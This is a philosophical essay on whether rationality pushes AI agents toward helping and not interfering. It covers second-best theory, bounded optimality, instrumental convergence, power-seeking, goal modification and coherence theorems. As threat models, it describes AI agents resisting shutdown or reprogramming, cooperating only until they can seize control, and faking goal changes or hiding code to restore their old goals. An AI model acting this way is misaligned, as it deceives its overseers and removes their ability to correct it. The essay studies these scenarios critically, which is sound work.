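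In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek reports Staffel's more general result that, for anyone with incoherent degrees of confidence, some nudge towards coherence is guaranteed to make them more accurate and reduce their exposure to Dutch books. Konek thinks Staffel's use of this result needs a small adjustment.

The result holds for only some nudges. Ann could also become coherent by jumping to 90% for rain and 10% for no rain, but if the day stays dry, that forecast will be much worse than her old one. According to Jackson, Staffel thinks her theory can be used to evaluate how rational people are, but not to work out how particular people should change their minds. She considers how to improve largely a question for psychology.

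Staffel distinguishes two ways of measuring distance from the ideal when there are several standards. One measures the distance to the nearest state that meets all the standards together, and the other measures the shortfall from each standard separately and then combines the results. The same choice would arise for Smith's ranking. A machine with superb skill and no concern for others might be close to the ideal if we averaged its scores, but very far from it if we measured how much of the machine we would have to change to meet every standard.

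Staffel's measures also don't take an agent's goals into account. A paperclip maximiser with Ann's beliefs about the weather could correct them and stop losing money, but it would still have the same goal and would spend the money it saved on making more paperclips.

AI researchers often use a simpler measure of rationality, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises. The measure is the "rationality parameter" *β* in a model where an agent's chance of making a choice *c* is proportional to exp(*β* × *U*(*c*)), and *U*(*c*) is how much the agent can expect to get of what it values. If one option is worth one unit more than the only alternative, an agent with *β* = 0 picks it half the time, one with *β* = 1 about 73% of the time, and one with *β* = 5 more than 99% of the time.

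If *U* counts paperclips, raising *β* brings the agent closer to being a perfect paperclip maximiser without changing what it wants. The formula assumes that how well an agent chooses is separate from what it values, so this doesn't refute Smith. But anyone who calls a system "more rational" in this sense has said nothing about its goals.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people make systematic errors as well as random ones, such as choosing differently when the same options are described in another way. An observer also can't tell how rational an agent is from its behaviour alone, without assuming something about what it wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

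### Gradually, at a threshold, or only at the limit

Even if we could perfectly measure an agent's distance from the ideal, an agent near the ideal might lack a feature that every ideal agent has, depending on how that feature appears as agents improve.

Some features of the ideal agent appear gradually as an agent becomes more rational. Jackson reports that Staffel compares becoming more rational to learning a language, where someone halfway to fluency already has many of the benefits. Staffel contrasts this with getting a dream job, where the second-best candidate gets nothing.

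Other features appear at a threshold. Hammerton and Patra's *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* describes a saver who is advised to put an extra $1,000 into a pension but has only $900. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, paying in $900 is a good second choice. If the government adds $1,000 only for those who pay in at least $1,000, the saver's $900 gets no government contribution. A threshold can also be far below the ideal. For example, an agent needs only to understand reasoned criticism, as most adults do, to have normative reasons in Smith's sense.

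A feature may also appear only at the limit. A regular polygon looks more like a circle as it gains sides, but it always has corners. Believing everything that follows from one's beliefs is also such a feature, because someone who works out a million more consequences still has infinitely many left.

Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, applies a related distinction to Cherniak's work. Some idealisations only simplify quantities and can be reversed, while others are "degenerate" and can't. Ignoring the friction on an icy slope seems reversible, because we can add a little back and get nearly the same result. Giving a thinker unlimited memory may not be, because much of what real thinkers do, such as deciding what to write down, would be pointless for it. Cherniak thinks that in many situations perfectly rational agents are more like phlogiston, the substance that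 chemists once wrongly believed burning things give off, than like the ideal gases of physics. Economists compare these agents to ideal gases, which real gases resemble.

Smith's derivation is compatible with all of these patterns. The desires to help and not to interfere might grow gradually, if an agent came to care about more of the agents it might depend on as it guarded against more dangers. They might instead appear at a threshold, for example when an agent can both follow Smith's argument and control itself. But a paperclip maximiser could follow the argument without acquiring these desires.

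The two desires might also appear only at the limit. An agent could remove one source of luck after another by copying its memory, then building a wall, then learning to detect lies. Each step would make its success more robust without requiring it to care about anyone. Smith's argument would require the two desires only if the agent had to remove all luck, which no real agent can do.

Smith ends his 2024 paper by saying it is "not absurd to hope" that people will eventually act as ideal agents do. But people can already understand moral criticism and often care about each other. Extending this hope to machines that start without that understanding or care would take a further argument.

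### The theory of second best

Whichever pattern is correct, an agent with only one of the ideal agent's two desires isn't necessarily better off than an agent with neither. A well-known result in economics shows why.

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if one market can't be competitive, it can be a mistake for governments to make all the others as competitive as possible. Economists had proved that perfectly competitive markets are efficient, in the sense that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off, but this doesn't mean that getting closer to perfect competition is always an improvement. Suppose a monopoly pollutes a river and nobody can stop the pollution. The monopoly keeps its price high and its output low. Breaking it up would bring the market closer to the ideal, but output would rise and the river would get dirtier.

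Hammerton and Patra state the theorem in general terms. Suppose the value of *y* depends on *x* and *z*, and is highest when *x* = *x*\* and *z* = *z*\*. If *z* can't be *z*\*, the best remaining choice of *x* need not be *x*\*, and the best remaining *z* need not be the one closest to *z*\*. They point out that philosophers often exaggerate this result. It shows only that the second-best option needn't resemble the ideal, not that the two must differ in every way. The theorem also doesn't apply when *x* and *z* contribute to *y* separately.

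They illustrate the difference with medicines, adapting an example from the philosopher David Estlund. Someone with a sprained ankle and dry eyes should ideally use both a pain-relieving rub and eye drops. If the chemist has run out of one, it is still good to use the other. Someone else needs Pill A for a dangerous heart condition and Pill B for Pill A's debilitating side effects. If Pill B is unavailable, taking Pill A alone may be a bad idea, even though it is closer to the ideal than taking nothing.

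Suppose a full dose of Pill A does 1 unit of good and 2 units of harm through side effects, and Pill B removes the side effects in proportion to its dose. With a full dose of both, the patient gains 1 unit. With only half a dose of Pill B, the side effects do 1 unit of harm, which cancels the benefit. With any less of Pill B, Pill A does more harm than good, so the best dose of Pill A is zero.

Estlund calls the mistaken inference the "fallacy of approximation". As Hammerton and Patra quote him, the mistake is to infer that because a set of conditions is good together, having more of them is always better than having fewer. They think his account is too narrow, because it doesn't cover cases of degree like the pension. They also think approximating an ideal is often sensible if one has some reason to believe that its parts don't depend on each other in the wrong way. For example, patients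 who know only that a doctor prescribed two pills for unrelated conditions can reasonably take one if they lose the other.

Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, argues that the second-best theorem is about finding the best option in general, not just about markets. He suggests that it may also apply to the rules for how imperfect thinkers should form beliefs. He adds that only certain obstacles to reaching an ideal call for surprising changes elsewhere, so an ideal being out of reach isn't enough to justify such changes.

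An ideal agent's features seem more like the heart pills than the rub and the eye drops. Great capability and self-control are excellent in an agent that wants to help and not to interfere, but they may only make an agent without these desires more dangerous to everyone else. For example, a burglar who gains self-control has one more feature of the ideal agent but will probably steal more.

Smith partly avoids this fallacy by treating the ideal agent as an adviser rather than a model to copy. He is more open to it when he suggests using similarity to the ideal world to decide how much weight to give to helping, not interfering and living as one likes. The mix closest to the ideal world's might work badly among people who are far from ideal, as he seems to recognise when he reduces people's obligations in his "brutal apocalypse".

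### When restraint pays only in good company

An agent could lose by moving towards the ideal, as in this invented example. Each percentage is how far an agent realises its aims, not counting the desire not to interfere.

- Where all agents want not to interfere, each realises 90% of its aims.
- Among agents without this desire, an agent that has it realises 40%.
- Among agents without this desire, an agent that also lacks it realises 60%.

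If everyone acquired the desire at once, each agent's ability to get what it wants would rise from 60% to 90%. If only one agent acquired it, that agent would become more like an ideal agent, but its ability to get what it wants would fall from 60% to 40%, perhaps because it would keep its promises to agents that break theirs.

Greater capability might not change this. If every agent got better at planning, so that the two figures rose from 60% and 40% to 66% and 44%, the agent without the desire would still be ahead. A process that changed agents one at a time, and kept only changes that helped them realise their aims, would never introduce the desire.

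When only some agents have the desire, the outcome also depends on how well an agent does if it lacks the desire while everyone else has it. Suppose such an agent realises 80% of its aims, because the others stop cooperating with it, and that results change linearly with the share of other agents that have the desire. If half of them have it, an agent with the desire realises 65% of its aims and one without it realises 70%. Having the desire is an advantage only when more than two-thirds of the others share it. The same process could therefore preserve the desire if it started above that share, but would eliminate it if it started below.

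If the agent without the desire would instead realise 95%, because it could exploit everyone else's restraint, having the desire would never benefit an agent. All the agents would still be better off if everybody had it than if nobody did, but each would do better still as the only one without it.

None of this refutes Smith, because he measures robustness in worlds that are only slightly less than ideal. If 95% of the other agents still have the desire, then in the version of the example with the 80% figure, an agent that has it realises 87.5% of its aims, while one that lacks it realises 79%. Smith would add that self-control can restrain the remaining 5%. So restraint can be both beneficial and secure near the ideal, even though it leaves an agent worse off far from it.

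The version with the 95% figure is more of a problem for his view, because in it the exception does better even in nearly ideal company. How much this matters depends on whether a selfish agent in good company is secure enough to be ideal, which was disputed earlier.

An agent that would fall from 60% to 40% may still have a reason not to interfere, because its ideal counterpart wants it not to interfere, though its other reasons might outweigh this one. The example counts only against expecting that getting better at realising their aims will give agents this desire.

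### The best agent that can actually exist

If an unlimited agent is a poor guide to what limited agents should be like, it may be better to ask which limited agent is best. In 1995, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard called bounded optimality. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better, on average, in its intended environments. Which program meets the standard therefore depends on the machine, the environments and the measure of success.

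A good chess program works differently from a perfect player. A player with unlimited time could follow every possible line of play to the end of the game and choose a move that was certain to be best. A real program that tried this would run out of time on its first move, so a good program ignores most lines and uses rough estimates to judge the positions it reaches. A faster computer may let it look further ahead, but the best program for that computer could also be built quite differently.

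Resource rationality applies the same idea to minds by asking how an agent can make the best use of limited time and mental effort. Anderson's explanation of why a good memory forgets is an early example. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend resource rationality as a way to understand many human biases together instead of listing them separately. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* contrasts approaches that change the standard of rationality in response to human limits, such as Cherniak's, with Kahneman and Tversky's research on how people fail to meet the usual standard.

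Limited agents may even do better by being less coherent. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that this happens often, though not always, and gives the example of someone choosing between three automatic cars:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A buyer could always take the cheaper car and consider safety only if the prices are equal. The buyer's choices will never contradict each other, but they will be silly, because saving a single dollar will outweigh any difference in safety. A better rule is to choose the safer car unless the prices differ by at least $1,000, and otherwise choose the cheaper one. Suppose car A is safer than car B, and B is safer than car C. A and B differ in price by less than $1,000, as do B and C, so the buyer prefers A to B and B to C. But C is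 $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer also prefers C to A, and the three preferences form a cycle.

An agent with unlimited time could avoid both faults by working out exactly how much each star is worth. The paper argues that when agents have to use simple rules, improving their choices often creates new ways to be inconsistent. It also argues that these agents do better with a variety of rules, because no single rule works well everywhere, even though different rules may give conflicting answers to the same question. So a rise in a language model's measured coherence wouldn't by itself show that it had become better at making decisions, and would show even less about whether it had come to care about anyone.

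Bounded optimality also doesn't require the desires Smith describes. Its definition works with any measure of success, including the number of paperclips. Smith's ideal agent has to be secure in every nearby circumstance, whereas a limited agent must decide which dangers are worth guarding against. If a limited agent rarely meets anyone who could harm it, the best program for its machine might devote no resources to restraint.

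A limited agent might also show restraint because of its limits. Suppose a delivery robot could sometimes save a minute by crossing a private garden, but working out whether the owner would mind takes longer than going around. The best program for the robot might include a standing aversion to entering gardens. With a much faster computer, the robot could instantly work out which owners were away and would never find out, and the best program might no longer include the aversion.

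## Could a capable agent come to help and not interfere for the sake of its own goals?

A delivery robot that keeps out of gardens to save computing time shows restraint without caring about anyone's garden. More capable agents could have similar reasons to behave well in more ways. A machine that wants only paperclips might keep its own reasoning sound, help people stay healthy and tell them the truth because doing so gets it more paperclips. If such reasons were strong enough, people could expect capable agents to behave much like Smith's ideal agent, even if his derivation fails.

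These instrumental reasons are a fairly good substitute for the ideal agent's concern with its own capacities, but a much worse one for its concern with everyone else's capacities.

### Looking after one's own capacities

Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal that extends into the future has a reason to survive, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because it can usually do more for the goal if it is still around. The same reasoning applies to Smith's two capacities. A machine that wants to make paperclips next year will need to know then where the steel is, so it has a reason to protect its memory and not to deceive its later self.

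But the reason lasts only as long as the capacities are useful. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent whose remaining task needed no thought could likewise give up its capacity to think without making any mistake about means and ends.

The reason also depends on what the later self will want. Suppose the paperclip maximiser learns that its owners will reprogram it to make postage stamps. Smith's ideal agent would want its later self to be able to realise its new desires too. The paperclip maximiser has no reason to want its later self to be good at making stamps and to use up the steel. It might even sabotage its own future abilities, though preventing the reprogramming would serve its goal better. Bostrom thinks that most agents have an instrumental reason to keep their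 final goals, and that for software this is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little if someone deletes one copy and another carries on with the same goal.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Bostrom's argument concerns only means-rationality, which requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. Abandoning a goal doesn't violate that requirement. If a machine swaps its paperclip goal for a stamp goal on Monday, it has no paperclip goal to neglect from then on.

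This may be right about what rationality requires, but what the machine will do depends on how it makes decisions on Sunday. If it still chooses whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips, it will refuse the change, even if accepting it wouldn't have been irrational.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also finds that agents will often keep their desires. He assumes that we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent wants, and treats its desires as a random draw from all possible desires. In one of his cases, the agent will later choose between two prizes, A and B. It can keep its present desires, or replace them now with desires that will make it choose A. The possible outcomes are A with its present desires, B with its present desires, and A with new desires. The agent will keep its present desires unless it likes A with new desires most. If each outcome is equally likely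 to be its favourite, it will keep them two times out of three.

Gallow imagines one exception, an agent that wants only to press a certain button. Pressing it would replace this desire with another, so the agent could keep the desire only by never pressing the button.

### Looking after other agents

Other agents' capacities matter to a paperclip maximiser if those agents can help it, retaliate against it or refuse to trade with it. It has a reason to train the engineers who run its furnaces and to pay for their doctors, but no such reason to help people whose work it doesn't need. It may also want the engineers to know a lot about steel but nothing about its plans.

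This kind of restraint depends on power. Suppose an agent can either cooperate with people and get 60 units of what it wants for certain, or try to seize control and get 100 units with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. The attempt is worth 100*p* on average, so an agent that maximizes expected value will cooperate only while *p* is below 0.6. If *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the value of an attempt rises from 30 to 90, and the agent will switch from cooperating to trying to seize control even though its goals haven't changed.

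An intrinsic desire not to interfere need not weaken in this way. Suppose the agent has such a desire and counts any attempt to seize control as a loss of 20 units, whether or not the attempt succeeds. It will now cooperate until *p* reaches 0.8. If it counts the attempt as a loss of 50 units, it will cooperate even when it is certain to win, because 100 − 50 is less than 60.

But an intrinsic desire can also be too weak to prevent interference. If control were worth 1,000 units, the agent that counts the attempt as a loss of 50 would go ahead once *p* passed 0.11. No gain would be large enough if the desire overrode all others, as in the 2013 version of Smith's argument, but his later versions don't require the desire to be that strong.

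The example also shows why a good record may be weak evidence of an agent's motives. If *p* is 0.3 this year and the agent expects it to be 0.9 next year, its best plan is to cooperate now and seize control later. Until then it may behave like an agent that wants not to interfere. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that wants only to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with people because that gets it the most digits. He writes that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity.

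People can influence these numbers while they still have some power. If they make cooperation worth 90 units to the agent, it will cooperate until *p* reaches 0.9. They can also keep *p* low, for example by not letting any one system control the electricity supply. Instrumental restraint can therefore be quite reliable between agents of similar strength, but people have to maintain it.

### Is power usually worth seizing?

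Whether a real agent would face a choice like this depends on what it wants. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, certain things, such as resources and better technology, would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Several philosophers have recently challenged the inference from the first claim to the second.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So even if power is useful to most agents, it doesn't follow that they will pursue it. If they do, they may pursue only a limited amount, just as most people want some money but very few want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe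 requires them to pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

Thorstad's example supports his point about usefulness and pursuit, but it gives no reason to expect restraint from a paperclip maximiser. He leaves the bank alone because he cares about things that the robbery would damage. An agent without such concerns would leave the bank alone only if robbing it didn't advance the agent's goals on balance.

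Gallow adds that whether an action is worthwhile depends on its drawbacks, which also depend on what the agent wants. A machine that loves calculating pi might not want to interrupt its calculations to take over the world, so acquiring resources could have greater drawbacks for a superintelligence than people sometimes assume. In the example above, the machine might get 99 units from being left alone.

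Gallow finds that agents with random desires have no general tendency to seek resources or even to survive. In a single choice between two actions, such an agent is just as likely to prefer either. In a series of choices, it does tend to prefer actions that may lead to more choices later, but this isn't the same as trying to stay alive. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so the agent will probably play.

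This tendency might even favour keeping people around, because other agents usually create more decisions. Gallow claims only that we can't tell from the tendency alone whether an agent is more likely to protect people or destroy them.

Other researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour power. Many of their proofs build on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with four connected places. Each of these five states gives some reward, and the agent goes to the one with the highest reward and stays there. If we shuffle the rewards at random, the highest will be in the room four times out of five, so most sets of rewards favour staying switched on.

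In reply, Thorstad replaces the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same reasoning implies that most agents would go there, so people could easily make them safe. It may be more plausible that a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland as one dull place. In that case, the number of states an option leads to is weak evidence of whether an agent will choose it.

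*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends a limited version of the thesis. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if it would let the agent do everything the other would, and more. In most real choices, though, each option closes off something that the other leaves open. An agent that would be happy with almost any outcome mainly wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that is hard to please mainly wants the power to bring about the few outcomes it favours.

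Near-absolute power, however, would tempt most agents, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty could achieve almost any goal. The exceptions are agents that already expected to do very well without it, or whose goals would be badly set back by the attempt to gain it. The paper concludes that the thesis may predict a good deal about agents with a good chance of such power, but relatively little about agents in a world of many rivals. An agent's instrumental reasons for restraint also weaken as its chance of gaining control rises, so people could rely on those reasons least when the temptation was greatest.

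An agent can sometimes gain power without taking it from others. In the paper's example, friends ordering a pizza all like the same toppings and are all too meek to object if one of them suggests something different, so each can get any pizza they want. But if agents want different things and won't give way, each can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it. An agent that seeks power then has a reason to interfere with the others.

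*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic problem. Arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and the paper questions whether existing accounts support his conclusion. Like the other objections, this weakens the case for expecting capable agents to seize power, but it doesn't show that they have a reason to help anyone.

### Changing one's goals to win trust

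An agent might also come to want different things because others would then treat it better. Bostrom allows this as an exception to goal preservation. If potential partners don't trust an agent to keep its side of a bargain, it may benefit from acquiring a final goal of honouring its commitments and letting others check that it has this goal.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this idea with an example in which an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, the AI has nothing to gain by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and is mean, which leaves them both worse off. If the AI could make itself want to keep its word, and Alice could see that it had, she would trust it.

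In the story that opens their paper, a paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers are likely to turn it off. It changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than it would if they turned it off. Later it gives a third of the weight to human flourishing, so that other people won't fear it. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

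This is more than ordinary instrumental restraint, because the new desires are intrinsic and can persist when the balance of power changes. Suppose that in the earlier example *p* is 0.3, and people offer the agent 70 units instead of 60 if it acquires a desire that makes it count seizing control as a loss of 50. It accepts for the extra 10 units. If *p* later rises to 0.9, trying to seize control is worth only 90 − 50 = 40, less than the 70 it gets by cooperating, so it keeps cooperating.

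An agent that foresaw this rise would be less willing to change its goals. Suppose *p* is 0.3 in the first year and 0.9 in the second. Over the two years, a real change is worth 70 + 70 = 140 by the agent's original goals, refusing is worth 60 + 90 = 150, and pretending is worth 70 + 90 = 160. So it will change its goals only if it can't fool people and they would treat it badly enough for refusing, for example by turning it off.

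Miller and colleagues recognise that an AI would have an incentive to pretend it had changed its goals. It might even make a real change but hide a virus near its code that would later restore its old goals. Others would therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake, and might distrust any AI that could make itself honest but chose not to. Changing its goals helps the AI only if it expects the change to advance its old goals, it cares how others will treat it, and they can at least partly observe its goals. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would have no reason to change.

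Miller and colleagues use this to distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis, which differ from Yudkowsky's strong and weak forms. Their strong version is that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. Their weak version is that for more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal, there is some environment where the two are compatible. An intelligent agent among powerful rivals might not keep a pure paperclip goal for long, which counts against the strong version. But a paperclip maximiser without rivals could keep it, so the weak version still holds, and this is enough for Bostrom's claim about which agents are possible.

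The goals that agents would adopt to influence each other might also be very different from those of Smith's ideal agent. An AI that has to split $100 with someone could benefit from a strong dislike of getting less than $80, and one that expects attacks could benefit from a desire for revenge. An AI could even be worse off if it can't lie. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knew that the castle was weak would destroy it, one who knew it was strong would leave it alone, and one who wasn't sure would only raid the fields. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so an attacker will infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and the AI will lose the castle half the time. If it can lie, the attacker won't believe what it says and will only raid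 the fields.

Miller and colleagues expect AIs' goals to change most where many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources and any that falls slightly behind dies. Each would have to replace almost all of its original goals with ones that make others treat it well, and they might all end up with nearly the same goals. That would be a real convergence of final goals, but these goals would give weight to other agents only so far as this helped an AI survive, and so would give none to infants, animals and perhaps most humans, who would have nothing to offer.

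### Agents too powerful to need trust

The philosopher David Gauthier makes a similar case for human beings in *Morals by Agreement*. He compares people who break an agreement whenever this benefits them with people who are disposed to keep fair agreements with others who will do the same. If others can tell them apart, those who keep agreements will get opportunities that the rest miss. So even someone who cares only about their own aims has a reason to become disposed to keep fair agreements. Unlike Miller and colleagues' AI, this person can keep their old aims and change only how they pursue them.

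Gauthier's argument assumes only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. Suppose an honest deal is worth 60 units, cheating a trusting partner is worth 100, and having no deal is worth 20. If partners trust a cooperator 80% of the time and always deal honestly with anyone they trust, the cooperator gets 52 units on average. A cheat gets 100 when trusted and 20 otherwise, which averages less than 52 if partners trust the cheat less than 40% of the time. If nobody can tell the two apart, partners also trust the cheat 80% of the time, and the cheat averages 84.

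Smith has some sympathy with this project because Gauthier, like him, tries to derive morality without starting from moral assumptions. But he objects that on Gauthier's theory only translucent people have moral obligations, which would leave out many normal adults. He makes a similar complaint about Gilbert Harman's *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975). According to Smith, Harman thinks that I can ascribe moral obligations only to people who share cooperative intentions with me, and that those intentions determine what the obligations are. This leaves out people with radically different moral beliefs, as well as powerful, selfish people who don't need to cooperate with anyone.

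Gauthier and Harman could accept that such people have no obligations, though Smith thinks this is plainly false. His objection counts against a theory of morality, because people usually think that a tyrant does wrong by oppressing those who can't resist. But someone predicting what a tyrant will do needs to know when cooperation stops benefiting the tyrant. A superintelligence would not have the kind of reason Gauthier gives for becoming a cooperator if it needed nothing from anyone and nobody could tell what it was disposed to do.

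## Does training push AI systems toward ideal coherence?

An agent that needs nothing from anyone else can still waste what it has. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A, then pays 1 unit to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again but is 3 units poorer, and it will repeat the cycle as long as someone offers the trades. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

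A company that trained a trading program with this flaw would soon notice the losses and fix the flaw, and a program that could rewrite itself might fix it first. So as AI systems become more capable, they may approach one ideal, that of having preferences that fit together. Whether this brings them closer to Smith's ideal agent depends on what fitting together requires.

### From circular preferences to utility

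The standard account of preferences that fit together comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proposed four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between options, where an option can be a gamble:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water.
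- **Continuity:** the same agent will give up a certain coffee for a gamble between tea and water if the chance of tea is high enough, and will keep the coffee if the chance is low enough.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

They proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher average utility, weighted by probability. This is called maximising expected utility. If tea is worth 10, coffee 6 and water 0, the agent prefers coffee to a 50% chance of tea and otherwise water, which is worth 5. But it prefers a 70% chance of tea and otherwise water, which is worth 7, to coffee.

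The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would come to resemble ideal rational agents. In a talk on the same argument, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles. He thinks markets and evolution tend to remove flaws like this, because competitors find and exploit them. A system that could inspect its own design would go further and look for every possible vulnerability, including those that nobody had exploited yet. Omohundro says it would have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

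He doesn't find this reassuring. He expects even a robot whose only goal is to win at chess to resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its designers are very careful.

### Agents that can't compare everything

People who write about AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to lose something it values for nothing in return. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that nobody has proved this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but it doesn't involve trades or losses. To show that violating an axiom exposes an agent to losses, someone has to construct a money pump, which is a series of trades that the agent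 would accept and that would leave it worse off. These constructions rest on assumptions that may be false.

Thornley's main example is completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make them prefer that pot. But the extra dollar may make no difference, because they can't compare the egg and the album that finely. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates the completeness axiom, so it can't be an expected-utility maximiser.

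An agent with gaps in its preferences seems vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose it starts with the egg. Its preferences allow it to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. It ends up worse off than it started.

But the agent doesn't have to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that it could follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After trading the egg for the album, it would refuse to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. He shows that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness. The policy also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can think ahead.

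This policy doesn't help an agent that strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Once the agent has turned down both A and C, the policy stops it from taking A, which it likes less than C, or keeping B, which it likes less than A. So Thornley leaves the case against circular preferences intact, but a capable agent could avoid them without becoming an expected-utility maximiser. He adds that the most careful money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness.

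One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem very dumb, and he replied that he was working on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, building on Thornley's later work, describe one possible use for such preferences. An assistant that gets more reward for easy tasks than for hard ones, and compares all outcomes on a single scale, has a reason to talk its user into giving it easier tasks. It would have no such reason if it could compare outcomes within each task but not between tasks. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to engineer this at scale. But if developers learned how, they would be deliberately training their systems to violate completeness, one of the four axioms.

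### What consistency costs

Even where an inconsistency can cause losses, an agent may not be better off overall without it. The philosopher Adam Bales argues that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser has considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits.

The benefits of coherence are limited because a circular preference does no harm until someone exploits it. That person has to know about the preference, want to exploit it, and have the right things to trade. People who take advantage of others rarely use money pumps. They lie, make threats, or use what they know about the stock market, and perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against these tactics.

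A company board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose that on a board of three, Alice and Bob would rather build a factory at X than at Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board will then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards still vote this way in ruthlessly competitive markets, presumably because the circular preferences do little harm in practice or because voting has other advantages.

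The effort an agent puts into being consistent could go into something else, such as learning more about the stock market. Consistency also takes computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Camara showing that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent could work out in a reasonable time which choices the axioms require. Such an agent has to approximate, which is the kind of compromise recommended in theories of resource rationality.

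Bales describes another drawback for an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and makes its successor consistent by having it prefer A to C. The successor will now give up resources to get A instead of C, which is worse by the designer's own preferences.

Bales still expects some pressure towards consistency. He thinks more capable systems will probably be harder to exploit, mostly in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This claim is weaker than Omohundro's, though Omohundro already allows for much of the difference in his proviso about the computation that full rationality requires.

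### When every choice maximises something

Bales has another objection, which would apply even if capable systems did maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to get the apple back. This looks like a money pump, but the agent's preferences aren't circular if it wanted a banana at the second moment, a carrot at the third and an apple at the fourth. In that case, it got exactly what it wanted each time for a penny.

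The same trick works for any behaviour, because someone can always invent a utility function that gives the highest score to whatever the agent did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it works even for an "agent" that does nothing. So the bare prediction that a superintelligence will maximise expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour.

As with Dennett's chess computer, the prediction is useful only if we assume something about what the agent wants. If it wants fruit and money and doesn't care when it has them, trading in a circle is a mistake, and a capable agent will probably stop.

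### What reinforcement learning rewards

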